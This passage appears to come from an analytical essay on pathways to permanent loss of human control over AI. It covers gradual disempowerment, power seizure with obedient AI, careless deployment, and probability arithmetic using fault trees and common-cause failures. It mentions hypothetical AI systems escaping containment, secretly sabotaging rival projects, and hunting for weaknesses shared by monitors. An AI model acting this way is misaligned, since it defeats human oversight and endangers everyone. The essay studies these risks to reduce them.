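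In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) argues that people are unlikely to let AI gradually disempower them. He objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that slows the process, such as the organised resistance that new technology has repeatedly provoked. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters broke threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers whom AI displaces are often highly skilled and may be better placed to organise. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The EU's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's grip on China's economy could each soften the change, so he thinks disempowerment everywhere at once is improbable.

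This is a serious gap in the scenario, but the historical cases show that people resist, not that resistance works. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of these revolts was often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues add that AI-assisted policing could make effective protest harder. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing, because a strike can change an employer's course while the employer still needs the strikers.

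Gradual disempowerment counts as a separate pathway because, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, it would remain a threat even if humanity survived the faster and more dramatic dangers. Making every AI system follow its designers' intentions would not prevent it, because those designers may intend to replace people.

### Seizure of lasting power by a human group

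A small group could use obedient AI to take power and keep it. The group would still control the AI, but everyone else would lose control over it. Solving alignment would not block this pathway and could make it easier, since the group needs systems that do as it says.

Rulers have so far needed many other people to carry out their orders. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this limits what rulers can do. If a government does too much harm to the population its soldiers and police come from, they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders, and the wider population can threaten revolt. This pathway starts when AI can do enough of the work of soldiers, police and officials for a ruler to manage without most of them, and a few people control those AI systems.

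The group then has to gain command of the automated forces, perhaps by lawful appointment or a coup. It removes its rivals and uses AI surveillance to break up opposition before its opponents can organise. To make its power last, it must also secure itself against other states.

A group that has taken office reaches the point of no return only when no combination of disobedience, revolt and outside pressure could remove it. Dictatorships have fallen after decades in power because soldiers changed sides or officials stopped obeying. The more of its forces a state has already automated, the less time there may be between the first unlawful order and the point of no return.

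Until then, the people whose cooperation the group needs can still reverse the seizure. They might be technicians who maintain the systems, officers whose authorisation the systems require, or foreign governments with their own forces. Requiring several independent people to authorise any use of automated forces would keep more people able to reverse a seizure.

The main reason for doubt is the scale of what the group has to achieve. Ord's "world in chains" requires a regime that covers the globe, so controlling one country would not be enough. Rival states with their own AI would resist. The regime would also have to settle who succeeds its leaders, stop its members from turning on one another, and keep its AI systems obedient for as long as it lasted. However, an automated regime might lack a weakness that helped bring down earlier tyrannies. Kulveit and colleagues note that past regimes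 still relied on people, which left those people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic human needs.

### Competitive or careless deployment

People can also lose the ability to correct AI systems without any person or machine trying to take it away. This starts when developers, firms or governments gain by deploying AI faster, or with fewer checks, than their rivals. Competition can produce results that no competitor wants, and AI Impacts notes that AI may intensify that competition.

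Kulveit and colleagues quote a scenario that Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described in 2023. Companies automate their internal work to operate faster. They then prefer to trade with other fully automated companies, because those deals are faster too. People fail to agree on when or how much to slow this down. Eventually the companies form a closed "production web" that supplies itself and has no commercial incentive to protect human well-being. The point of no return would come when people could no longer interrupt the web's supplies or do without what it provides. Before then, governments could still agree to force companies to keep human suppliers and human decision-makers.

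Carelessness could have the same effect without a web of companies. Suppose that hospitals, payments and the power grid come to depend on one AI system, and the operators save money by dismissing the staff who could run these services by hand. At first, restoring manual operation would take one week, but each year it would take a week longer as skills fade and old equipment disappears. Society can hold out for three weeks without the services. If the system breaks down within the first two years, people face a terrible few weeks and then recover. If it breaks down after five years, restoring manual operation takes six weeks, which is longer than society can hold out.

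Until the breakdown, the operators can rehire staff, practise manual operation and buy a second system from another supplier. The point of no return is therefore the day of the breakdown, although the operators made the decisions behind it years earlier.

Jedlička uses railways to show how a single political event can fix a standard for a long time. Parliament settled Britain's "gauge war" over the width of railway track with an act of 1846, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped make the same gauge standard in the United States. Sunk costs and habit make an entrenched technology expensive to replace, but the American case suggests that it is possible, since that gauge replaced more than twenty incompatible ones already in use.

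A society that has lost one means of correction usually has others. Removing one does no harm until something else goes wrong, and in many scenarios that something is one of the other three pathways. It is therefore unclear whether careless deployment is a pathway at all.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh sorts existential risks from AI by how they develop. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt large-scale event causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Under the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society's resilience until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse.

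A decisive catastrophe starts with one superintelligent system, whose effects reach nearly every part of society and accelerate immediately. An accumulative catastrophe, by contrast, starts with many AI systems that each cause local harm. The effects spread along particular connections between sectors and amplify one another over time, with partial recoveries along the way.

Kasirzadeh sets her illustration in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals use insecure household devices to attack infrastructure, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, mutual distrust hampers any joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

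In a decisive case, observers can at least watch a particular system, even if the crossing happens in secret. In an accumulative case, the blackout is the obvious event, but a more resilient society might have recovered from the same attack. Society loses this resilience gradually, so its chance of recovery declines over years and then drops at the trigger. The point of no return may even come before the trigger. If a weakened society needed five years without a serious shock to rebuild its resilience, and such shocks arrived about every two years, it would have little chance of getting those five years.

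Kasirzadeh accordingly recommends two kinds of oversight. For decisive risks, she proposes central monitoring of advanced AI development, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that each follow one sector and share their data, much as financial regulators track systemic risk. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that could help, such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation. These would show the direction of change, though nobody yet knows what values would be too high.

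Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread fast, but societies recovered from it, so it does little to show that a collapse would be permanent.

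The four pathways do not fit neatly into her two types. Takeover by a superintelligent system is the standard example of the decisive type. Gradual disempowerment resembles the accumulative type but needs neither a trigger nor a collapse, because institutions could keep working efficiently while people lost their influence over them. A human group might seize power in a day, after the state had spent years automating its army.

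### Separate pathways and variants of one

A long list of scenarios can make the danger look more varied than it is. For example, an AI escaping through a software flaw and an AI escaping by persuading an employee may be separate entries even though the two scenarios differ in only one step.

To tell whether two scenarios are separate pathways, an analyst can first write out the steps of each, from the starting condition to the point of no return. Chin does this by naming a hazard, an event and a consequence, then charting the links between them. For a biological attack, the hazard is an AI model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of the biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

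The analyst then marks the steps the two scenarios share. If blocking one shared step would stop both scenarios, they are variants with respect to that step. Some steps, such as the development of highly capable AI, belong to nearly every pathway. It is best to treat these as a condition on which all the estimates depend, and to compare the remaining steps.

Finally, the analyst has to assign each overlapping case to one branch to avoid counting it twice. A workable rule is to choose the pathway that reached the point of no return first. In one of Sotala's scenarios, companies and governments hand over functions until AIs make all the decisions. This would count as a takeover if those AIs later turned against people who could still have taken the decisions back, and as gradual disempowerment if people had already lost that ability. In another of his scenarios, Google follows the advice of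 a strategy AI, which secretly sabotages other AI projects until Google dominates the world. This would be a human seizure of power if Google's managers could still have overruled the AI, and an AI takeover if they could not.

Careless deployment can appear in all four branches, as these invented cases show.

| Case | What crosses the point of no return | Branch |
|---|---|---|
| A developer skips safety tests and releases a misaligned system | The system can defeat every response people have | Takeover |
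| Ministries hand decisions to AI and keep nobody who could take them back | Citizens and officials lose their last means of revising the arrangement | Gradual disempowerment |
| An army buys automated forces that obey a single commander, who then seizes power | Nobody can refuse, resist or remove the commander | Seizure by a human group |
| Operators scrap their manual backup, and the AI system breaks down | Society cannot hold out until services return | Careless deployment |

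In the first three cases, carelessness makes another pathway more likely. Such a contributor is usually called a risk factor, and *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) applies the term to systems well below human level, including those then in use. In the fourth case, no system has hostile goals, no group gains power and no long transfer of authority is needed, so careless deployment counts as a separate pathway.

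Suppose an analyst has collected 20 scenarios and finds carelessness in 14 of them. Six of the 14 belong under takeover, three under gradual disempowerment, one under seizure by a human group, and the remaining four under careless deployment. If the analyst had also counted the other ten under careless deployment, the branches would have added up to 30 scenarios instead of 20. Assigning each scenario to one branch only prevents double counting. A rule against careless deployment could still help in all 14 cases, and a cause that several pathways share still affects how their probabilities combine.

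Sienicki and Sienicki also caution that evidence for one step, such as proof that a system can evade its monitors, does not automatically support the whole pathway, because each later step needs its own argument.

### How researchers spread their probabilities

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, most of them at leading research organisations in the field, and 75 (56%) replied. The survey asked them to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and to estimate the probability that each of several scenarios had caused it. The results, published as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), therefore show how researchers divide the risk among the scenarios, but not how large they think it is.

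| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of world domination |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 | Training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence, and they later fail catastrophically |
| "What failure looks like", part 1 | AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence over the future |
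| War | Developments in AI lead to or worsen a war between humans, which causes the catastrophe |
| Misuse | Somebody causes the catastrophe by deliberately misusing AI |
| Other | Anything else |

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". The means were between 15% and 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other". The median respondent gave a combined 50% to the first three scenarios, which all involve misaligned AI.

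Individual researchers thought some scenarios were more likely than others. Almost two thirds (64%) gave at least three scenarios 10% or less each, and at least one respondent gave each scenario 70% or more. For "Superintelligence", the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. The average distance from the mean was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. It would have been about 28 points if respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different answer. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (completely certain).

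The survey assigned overlapping cases to a single scenario. Part 1 of "What failure looks like" excluded cases in which part 2 or "Superintelligence" also occurred, and the misuse scenario excluded misuse in a war that AI had brought about. Clarke and colleagues later acknowledged that the scenarios were still not cleanly exclusive. They also accepted a commenter's criticism that their definition of a catastrophe "due to AI" technically included cases in which people had too little AI, such as a nuclear war that a well-aligned system would have prevented. They doubted that this had distorted the results much, but advised readers to treat the figures with caution.

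The survey's categories fit the four pathways only loosely. Part 1 of "What failure looks like" comes closest to gradual disempowerment, misuse covers much more than a seizure of power, and careless deployment has no category of its own. The respondents worked on AI risk and answered more than four years before Kulveit and colleagues published their paper. In its large survey of machine learning researchers, AI Impacts asked about the overall chance of extinction, which is a different quantity.

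"Other" received a higher median than any named scenario. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had never appeared in a public write-up. Apart from "Superintelligence", almost all the named scenarios had become prominent only in the four years or so before the results came out.

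## How the probabilities of independent pathways combine

The survey asked researchers to assume a catastrophe had happened and divide the probability among its possible causes. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe itself, an analyst needs a probability for each pathway and a rule for combining them. The rule below holds for independent pathways; if they share causes, the result can be too high or too low.

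### The chance of avoiding every pathway

The easiest way to find the chance that something goes wrong is to start with the chance that nothing does. If a pathway has probability p₁ of crossing the point of no return, people avoid it with probability 1 − p₁. Having avoided it, they are no more or less likely to avoid an independent pathway with probability p₂, so they avoid both with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Each further pathway adds another factor. The total probability is whatever remains:

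total probability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) derives the same formula for a system that fails if any one of several parts fails.

Suppose five independent pathways, A to E, have probabilities of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8% over the same period. Out of 1,000 worlds that start out alike, 2% would reach a point of no return through pathway A, 4% of the remaining worlds would reach one through pathway B, and so on.

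| Pathway | Probability | Worlds that cross | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 20 | 980 |
| B | 4% | 39 | 941 |
| C | 5% | 47 | 894 |
| D | 6% | 54 | 840 |
| E | 8% | 67 | 773 |

In all, 227 of the 1,000 worlds cross, so the total probability is 22.7%. That is nearly three times the largest single value, 8%, and a little less than the sum, 25%. Pathway E adds 67 worlds instead of 80 because 160 have already crossed through the other four pathways. Listing the pathways in a different order would change the rows but not the final count.

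The total probability can be high even when every pathway looks minor. Ten independent pathways at 3% each give a total of 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26.3%, which is more than the five pathways give.

The formula also shows how small each probability must be for the total to be acceptable. If people want to be 90% sure of avoiding all of five equally likely pathways, each can have a probability of at most 2.1%. With ten pathways, the limit is about 1%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) mentions the same difficulty with safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe. High confidence in the overall claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim that supports it.

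### When simple addition works

Adding the probabilities is exact when the pathways are mutually exclusive, meaning that no two can happen together. A die cannot show both a two and a five on one throw, so the chance of one or the other is 1/6 + 1/6. But the chance of a two or an even number is not 1/6 + 1/2, because that sum counts the two twice. For any two events,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

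For pathways D and E, this gives 6% + 8% − 0.48%, or 13.52%. For all five pathways, the individual probabilities add up to 25% and those of the ten possible pairs add up to 2.40%, so subtracting the pairs leaves 22.60%. This is too low, because a world in which exactly three pathways occur is added three times and subtracted three times, so it isn't counted at all. Adding back the probabilities of the triples, which total 0.11%, gives 22.71%, and the remaining corrections are negligible.

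People can cross a point of no return only once. If pathway D has already removed human control, E cannot remove it again. The 8% for E therefore means the chance that E would cause the crossing during the period if no other pathway did so first. An analyst could instead estimate the chance that E actually causes the crossing before any other pathway does. These first-crossing events are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up exactly to the total, which is 22.7% in the example. Mixing the two kinds of estimate gives a wrong total. For instance, putting first-crossing probabilities into the product formula would subtract the overlaps a second time.

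For small probabilities, addition is also a good approximation when the pathways can overlap. If two independent pathways have a 1% chance each, the sum is 2% and the exact answer is 1.99%. Vesely and colleagues call this the "rare event approximation". In one chapter, they say the sum is accurate to within about 10% if each event has a probability below 10%, but in another they apply that 10% limit to the total.

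Only the condition on the total is reliable. Every pathway in these examples is below 10%, but the error grows with their number:

| Independent pathways | Sum | Exact total |
|---|---|---|
| The five in the example | 25% | 22.7% |
| Ten at 3% | 30% | 26.3% |
| Fifty at 2% | 100% | 63.6% |
| Twenty at 9% | 180% | 84.8% |

By contrast, when the exact total is 10%, the sum for independent pathways cannot exceed about 10.5%. Vesely and colleagues point out that the error is on the cautious side, because the sum is never lower than the true probability. But anyone who added up the fifty pathways would conclude that disaster was certain, when the chance of avoiding it would still be better than one in three.

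### The steps inside a pathway

The multiplication rule for conditional probabilities extends to a pathway with more than two steps. For three steps,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Pathway E might consist of three steps. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a developer deploys a misaligned system. If that happens, there is a 50% chance that the system escapes supervision, and if it escapes, a 40% chance that every attempt to regain control fails. Multiplying these gives an 8% chance that all three steps occur.

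Ignoring the word "given" can make an estimate much too low or too high. Suppose the analyst looked up how often people fail to regain control across all AI incidents, most of them minor, and found 10%. Using that figure for the last step would give 2% for the pathway instead of 8%. A card problem from the handbook gives an estimate that is too high. In two draws from a full pack, the chance of at least one ace is 14.9%, and so is the chance of at least one king. Multiplying them gives a 2.2% chance of drawing one of each. The true chance is 1.2%, because if one card is an ace, only one draw is left for the king.

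*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report based on a workshop with 22 experts, found that most current AI risk models assume their inputs are independent, usually without good reason. For example, an AI model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at evading detection. If an attack requires creating malware and then evading detection, success at the first step is evidence that the second will succeed too.

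### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

In a conjunctive model, disaster happens only if several conditions all hold, so it cannot be more likely than the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model such as Sotala's, any one condition is enough, so disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that both are simplifications, since a disaster might happen if A and B are both true or if C alone is true.

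A fault tree can represent such mixtures. It is a diagram that works backwards from an unwanted "top event" to its causes. Under an AND gate, all the causes must occur, so their probabilities multiply. Under an OR gate, any one is enough, so independent causes combine by the product formula. According to Jackson and colleagues, the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure.

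One of the handbook's examples is a system that supplies water to a reactor through one valve and two pumps, with either pump enough on its own. The top event, "no flow of water to reactor", occurs if the valve fails closed or if both pumps fail. These are the tree's two minimal cut sets, meaning combinations of failures that cause the top event and in which every failure is needed. The valve and one pump failing together would also stop the water, but that combination is not minimal, because the valve failure alone would be enough.

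Suppose the valve has a 1% chance of failing, each pump has a 10% chance, and the failures are independent. Both pumps fail with a probability of 10% × 10%, or 1%, so the system fails with a probability of 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99%. The two pumps together contribute as much risk as the valve.

In a larger tree, the same failure often appears in several places, and calculating gate by gate then goes wrong. The handbook works through a tree that describes the same system in a roundabout way. Its top event requires two things:

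- at least one of the three parts fails; and
- the valve fails, or both pumps fail.

With the invented figures, these have probabilities of 19.81% and 1.99%. Multiplying them gives 0.39%, about a fifth of the right answer, 1.99%. The two are not independent, because the first is true whenever the second is. To avoid the mistake, the analyst lists every combination of part failures that satisfies both lines, then strikes out each one that contains a smaller sufficient combination. This removes valve plus pump 1 and valve plus pump 2, leaving only the valve alone and the pair of pumps. Vesely and colleagues do this by hand for small trees and recommend computer programs for large ones.

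A pathway to a point of no return is much like a minimal cut set, except that the steps of a pathway happen in a certain order, while a cut set lists only what has to go wrong. The product formula applies directly to minimal cut sets only if no two sets share a failure and the individual failures are independent.

### Barrett and Baum's fault tree for superintelligence

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) applied the method to one family of AI scenarios. In these scenarios, a "seed AI" that can improve itself produces a series of increasingly intelligent AIs, a process known as takeoff, until one or more are far more intelligent than people in every respect. The superintelligence then gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to cause a global catastrophe.

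Six conditions must all hold for this to happen. The first three put a superintelligence in a position to dominate the world, and the other three make its actions unsafe.

| Condition | Alternative causes in the tree |
|---|---|
| Takeoff can produce a superintelligence | None listed |
| People create a seed AI | A new design, an emulation of a whole human brain, or another type |
| Containment fails | Limits on takeoff fail, developers do not contain the superintelligence, or it escapes |
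| Human attempts to make its goals safe fail | No attempt, a flawed theory, faulty implementation, interference by an adversary, or another failure |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | None listed |
| Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely | None listed |

AND and OR gates alternate within a single branch. Brain emulation, for example, needs three steps: scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital model, and running the model. Suppose each step has a 50% chance given the one before, which makes 12.5% for emulation. If a new design has a 40% chance and other types 10%, and the three routes are independent, the chance that somebody creates a seed AI is

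1 − 0.6 × 0.875 × 0.9 = 53%

In this invented example, the other five conditions in the table have probabilities of 90%, 50%, 50%, 90% and 95%, each conditional on those before it. The chance of catastrophe is then about 10%, far below the probability of any single condition.

Barrett and Baum did not always know which kind of gate to draw. For example, they listed four types of safety measure that developers might build into a seed AI: safe goals, goals that stay stable as the AI improves itself, openness to training during takeoff, and anything else. If any one of the four is enough for safety, disaster requires all of them to fail, so the gate is an AND. If safety needs all four, a single failure is enough for disaster, so the gate is an OR. They drew an "AND/OR?" gate and suggested assigning a probability to each possibility. If every measure had an independent 20% chance of failing,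 the AND gate would give a 0.16% chance of disaster and the OR gate 59%. Better estimates of each measure's chance of failing would help little until somebody settled which gate is right.

The paper is also unclear about whether the gate for containment is an OR or an AND. According to one sentence, containment fails if either the limits on takeoff or the containment of the superintelligence fails, but according to the next, the AI must both take off and escape containment. The second reading makes more sense, since people might still contain an AI that had already taken off. If the two failures were independent and each had a 50% chance, the probability that containment fails would be 75% under the first reading and 25% under the second.

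Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities to any part of the tree. They explained that many of the values were highly uncertain and that estimating them rigorously would have taken much more research than the paper allowed. They also expected the tree's structure to change, because the field was young and had no consensus on what makes an AI's goals safe. They still considered estimating the probabilities carefully an important task for later work.

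Even without numbers, the tree shows where interventions could act. Barrett and Baum included five: review boards for risky research, support for safety research, enhancement of human abilities, confinement of AI systems, and the use of some AIs to restrain others. An intervention can affect different branches differently. A review board might be fairly good at stopping a large project that imitates parts of the human brain, but less effective against an AI that emerged from networks already in operation.

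### What the inputs must have in common

The handbook requires a top event to specify a "what" and a "when", as in "rupture of pressure tank after the start of pumping". Probabilities from different pathways can be combined in one formula only if they refer to the same "what" and "when".

The probability of a point of no return is the probability that people permanently lose control. This event is broader than extinction and narrower than an AI escaping supervision, so an estimate for either of those can't be used in its place. Barrett and Baum's tree has a different top event, the harm that a superintelligence with a decisive advantage may go on to do. They assumed, without endorsing the view, that such a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. But people could already have lost control for good once the first three conditions held. With the invented numbers, those three have a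 combined probability of 24%, compared with 10% for all six.

Probabilities can be combined only if they cover the same period. An analyst who wants to combine a 4% chance by 2035 with a 5% chance by 2100 first has to restate both for one period, and the restated figures depend on how each risk is spread over the years.

The estimates also have to rest on the same background assumptions. If one estimate assumes that governments respond vigorously to early warnings and another assumes that they do nothing, the combined figure describes no possible future. When several estimates are conditional on the same development, the analyst should combine them before multiplying by the probability of that development. Suppose the five probabilities from A to E all assume that somebody builds highly capable AI, and that this has a 50% chance of happening. The overall risk from the five is then half of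 22.7%, or 11.4%. Halving each probability before combining them would give 11.9%, because the formula would treat the arrival of capable AI as five independent events instead of one.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue against multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors in a universal formula, because each factor's importance depends on the pathway and the endpoint. For example, a person can do severe harm with a system that has little autonomy, so a low autonomy score should not lower the estimate for misuse.

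The formula covers only the listed pathways. An unlisted, independent pathway with a 5% chance would raise the total in the five-pathway example from 22.7% to 26.6%. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on the risk. That is true only if the estimates for the listed pathways are sound, since overestimating them can add more to the total than the omitted pathways would.

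## When pathways share causes or trigger one another

The total of 22.7% for pathways A to E holds only if the pathways are independent. Pathways to a permanent loss of control over AI probably aren't, because one failure can trigger another and several pathways depend on the same conditions, such as how hard alignment is or how well governments respond to warnings.

### Limits that hold for any set of pathways

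The total for the five pathways is at least 8%, because the other four cannot take away any of the worlds in which pathway E would cross. It is at most 25%, the sum of the five, because overlaps can only make the sum too high. The same limits hold for any list, however its pathways are linked:

largest single probability ≤ total probability ≤ sum of all the probabilities

If the sum exceeds 100%, the upper limit is 100%.

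The total is 8% if A, B, C and D would cross only in worlds where E would cross too, and 25% if the pathways are mutually exclusive. If they are independent, the total is near the top of that range, because unlikely events seldom coincide by chance. Wrongly assuming that these five pathways are independent could therefore make the total almost three times too high, but at most 2.3 percentage points too low.

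For a long list of pathways, the limits on the total probability are often too wide to be very useful. With fifty pathways at 2% each, the total could be anything from 2% to 100%. To narrow the range, the analyst has to work out what the pathways have in common.

### One cause behind several pathways

Suppose alignment may be hard or easy, with even odds. If it is hard, each of five pathways has a 20% chance of crossing. If it is easy, each has a 2% chance. The average for each pathway is 11%, and putting that figure into the product formula gives

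1 − 0.89⁵ = 44.2%

This is too high. The pathways in this example are independent within each case, but not across the two. The right method is to apply the formula to each case separately and then average the results:

| Case | Calculation | Total probability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard | 1 − 0.8⁵ | 67.2% |
| Alignment is easy | 1 − 0.98⁵ | 9.6% |
| Average at even odds | | 38.4% |

The total is lower than 44.2% because the crossings cluster. Out of 1,000 worlds, each pathway would cross in 110 if no other crossed first, which makes 550 potential crossings under either calculation. If the pathways were independent, these would be spread over 442 worlds. With the shared cause, most of them fall in the 500 worlds where alignment is hard, so more of them overlap and all 550 cover only 384 worlds.

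One pathway crossing its point of no return is also evidence that the others will. Learning that one will cross would raise the chance that alignment is hard from 50% to 91%, and the chance that each of the other pathways crosses from 11% to 18.4%.

A stronger shared cause lowers the total further. If each pathway had a 22% chance when alignment was hard and no chance when it was easy, each pathway's average chance would still be 11%, but the total would be 35.6%. In the extreme case, a single condition with an 11% chance would set off all five pathways, and nothing else could set off any of them. The total would then be 11%, the lower limit.

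These comparisons all keep the individual probabilities fixed, but discovering a shared cause can raise the total a great deal if the original figures for each pathway didn't include that cause. An analyst who had assumed that alignment was easy would have put each pathway at 2% and the total at 9.6%. Allowing for the hard case raises the total to 38.4%.

The example also assumes that hard alignment makes every pathway more likely. That may not be true of AI, because a group that wants to seize lasting power needs systems that obey it. Suppose takeover by misaligned AI has a 20% chance if alignment is hard and 2% if it is easy, while seizure by a human group has a 2% chance if alignment is hard and 20% if it is easy. Each still averages 11%. The chance that at least one happens is 21.6% in either case, compared with 20.8% if they were independent and 20.0% if hard alignment made both more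 likely. The differences are small with only two pathways, but the shared cause now raises the total above the figure for independent pathways instead of lowering it.

### Safeguards that fail together

If two safeguards against the same pathway each fail 10% of the time and are independent, both fail at once 1% of the time, as with the two pumps in the earlier fault tree. A link between the safeguards tends to raise that figure, and with it the probability of the pathway. If they always fail together, the figure is 10%, so assuming independence could make the estimate ten times too low. The same assumption causes a smaller error in the probability that at least one of two pathways occurs. If each pathway has a 10% probability, that combined probability is 19% if they are independent and between 10% and 20% however they are linked.

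Reactor safety analysts have long faced this problem because reactors rely on duplicate pumps, valves and generators. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines common cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". In its plant models, the term covers only the links that the fault tree does not already show. If two pumps depend on one power cable, for example, the analyst can show the cable's failure as a separate event. A mistake that a mechanic might repeat on both pumps is harder to show this way, so the analyst would include it in an allowance for common causes.

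The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988) sets out four stages of analysis. Analysts draw the fault tree, identify groups of components that could plausibly fail together, use records of past multiple failures to estimate how often they do, and recalculate the tree with the common causes included.

The simplest way to make the estimate is the beta-factor model. Let Q be the probability that a safeguard fails, and let β be the share of its failures that come from a common cause. For two safeguards,

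P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term is the chance that the common cause disables both safeguards, and the second is the chance that each fails for a separate reason. If Q is 10% and a fifth of failures have a common cause, the result is 2% + 8% × 8%, or about 2.6%. That is more than two and a half times the 1% chance if the failures were independent, although each safeguard is equally reliable in both cases.

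Adding more safeguards of the same kind helps much less than independence would suggest:

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a fifth of failures have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.00% |

Adding more of these safeguards can't bring the chance that they all fail below 2%, because the common cause disables every one of them. Making the safeguards less alike would help more. If only a twentieth of failures had a common cause, two safeguards would both fail 1.4% of the time, which is less often than five similar ones would all fail.

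PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a software manual, describes the model as the most basic of its kind and explains that it assumes every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs. A real cause might disable only three of five safeguards, in which case the model would overstate the chance that all five fail.

Estimating β also requires data on joint failures, which are rare even in reactors. In its guide, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore tells analysts not to ignore components that still work but have a visible defect, such as a pump that runs while leaking oil. Such cases provide information about causes and how failures spread. AI developers have no comparable operating history for their safeguards, so any β for those safeguards is largely a guess.

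A shared language model is one possible common cause, since two monitoring systems built on it may both miss the same trick. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models, infrastructure or decision pipelines. They add that the same institutions may support both prevention of a catastrophe and recovery from it, so losing them could weaken both.

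Reactor data may also be too optimistic a guide for systems that work against their operators. Unlike a pump, a capable AI system might look for a weakness common to a safeguard and its backup, and if it succeeded, a larger proportion of failures would be joint.

### Both effects in one calculation

A shared safeguard can make each pathway more likely and also make the pathways more likely to occur together. Suppose each of five pathways has a 50% chance of starting, and the same two monitors have to catch all five. There is a 2% chance that a common cause disables both monitors for the whole period. Otherwise, each monitor has an independent 8% chance of missing any given pathway.

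If the common cause occurs, people cross the point of no return when at least one of the five pathways starts. The chance of that is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%, so the 2% of worlds with the common cause contribute 1.9 percentage points to the total. In the other 98%, each pathway has a 0.32% chance of starting and getting past both monitors, which adds about 1.6 points. The total is 3.5%.

| What the analyst allows for | Each pathway | Total for all five |
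|---|---|---|
| No common cause | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Common cause within each pathway, but independent pathways | 1.3% | 6.4% |
| Common cause across all five pathways | 1.3% | 3.5% |

Ignoring the common cause gives a total that is too low. Correcting the individual pathways but then combining them as if they were independent gives 6.4%, which is even further from the correct total.

### When one failure triggers another

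If alignment is hard, two pathways may both become more likely without either causing the other. Stopping the first would not make the second less likely. If one pathway triggers another, however, the first failure itself changes the chance of the second.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a thief steals an advanced AI model. People could recover from the theft alone. A particular pathway has a 5% chance of crossing the point of no return if the theft does not happen and a 40% chance if it does. The overall probability of the pathway is

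10% × 40% + 90% × 5% = 8.5%

An analyst who studied the pathway without considering theft might report 5%. Preventing the theft would lower the true figure from 8.5% to 5%. But if the theft were only a symptom of careless management, and the carelessness made the pathway more likely, better locks would leave the figure at 8.5%.

The theft may also have an earlier cause. For example, a company racing other developers might spend less on security, which makes theft more likely. Each event in such a chain can make the next more likely without making it certain.

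One trigger can also affect several pathways. Suppose the theft has a 10% chance of happening and raises the probability of each of three otherwise independent pathways from 5% to 20%. The chance that at least one pathway occurs is 48.8% if the theft happens and 14.3% if it does not, for a weighted average of 17.7%. Each pathway has an overall probability of 6.5%, so treating them as independent would give 18.3%. The trigger raises each pathway's probability, but it also makes the pathways overlap, which is why the total is below 18.3%.

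Triggering adds to the total only if the first failure is recoverable. Suppose one pathway has a 10% chance of crossing the point of no return. A second has a 5% chance if the first has not crossed and a 40% chance if it has. The total is 10% + 90% × 5%, or 14.5%. The 40% does not enter the calculation because by then people have already lost control. Treating the pathways as independent and using the second's overall probability of 8.5% would give 17.65%, which is too high because it counts some cases as new crossings when the first pathway had already crossed.

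An early failure can also make later ones less likely. If the theft alarmed governments into imposing strict controls, the chance of the pathway might fall from 5% to 2% after a theft, making its overall probability 4.7%. Analysts therefore need to establish the direction of each link as well as its strength.

### What experts said about climate tipping points

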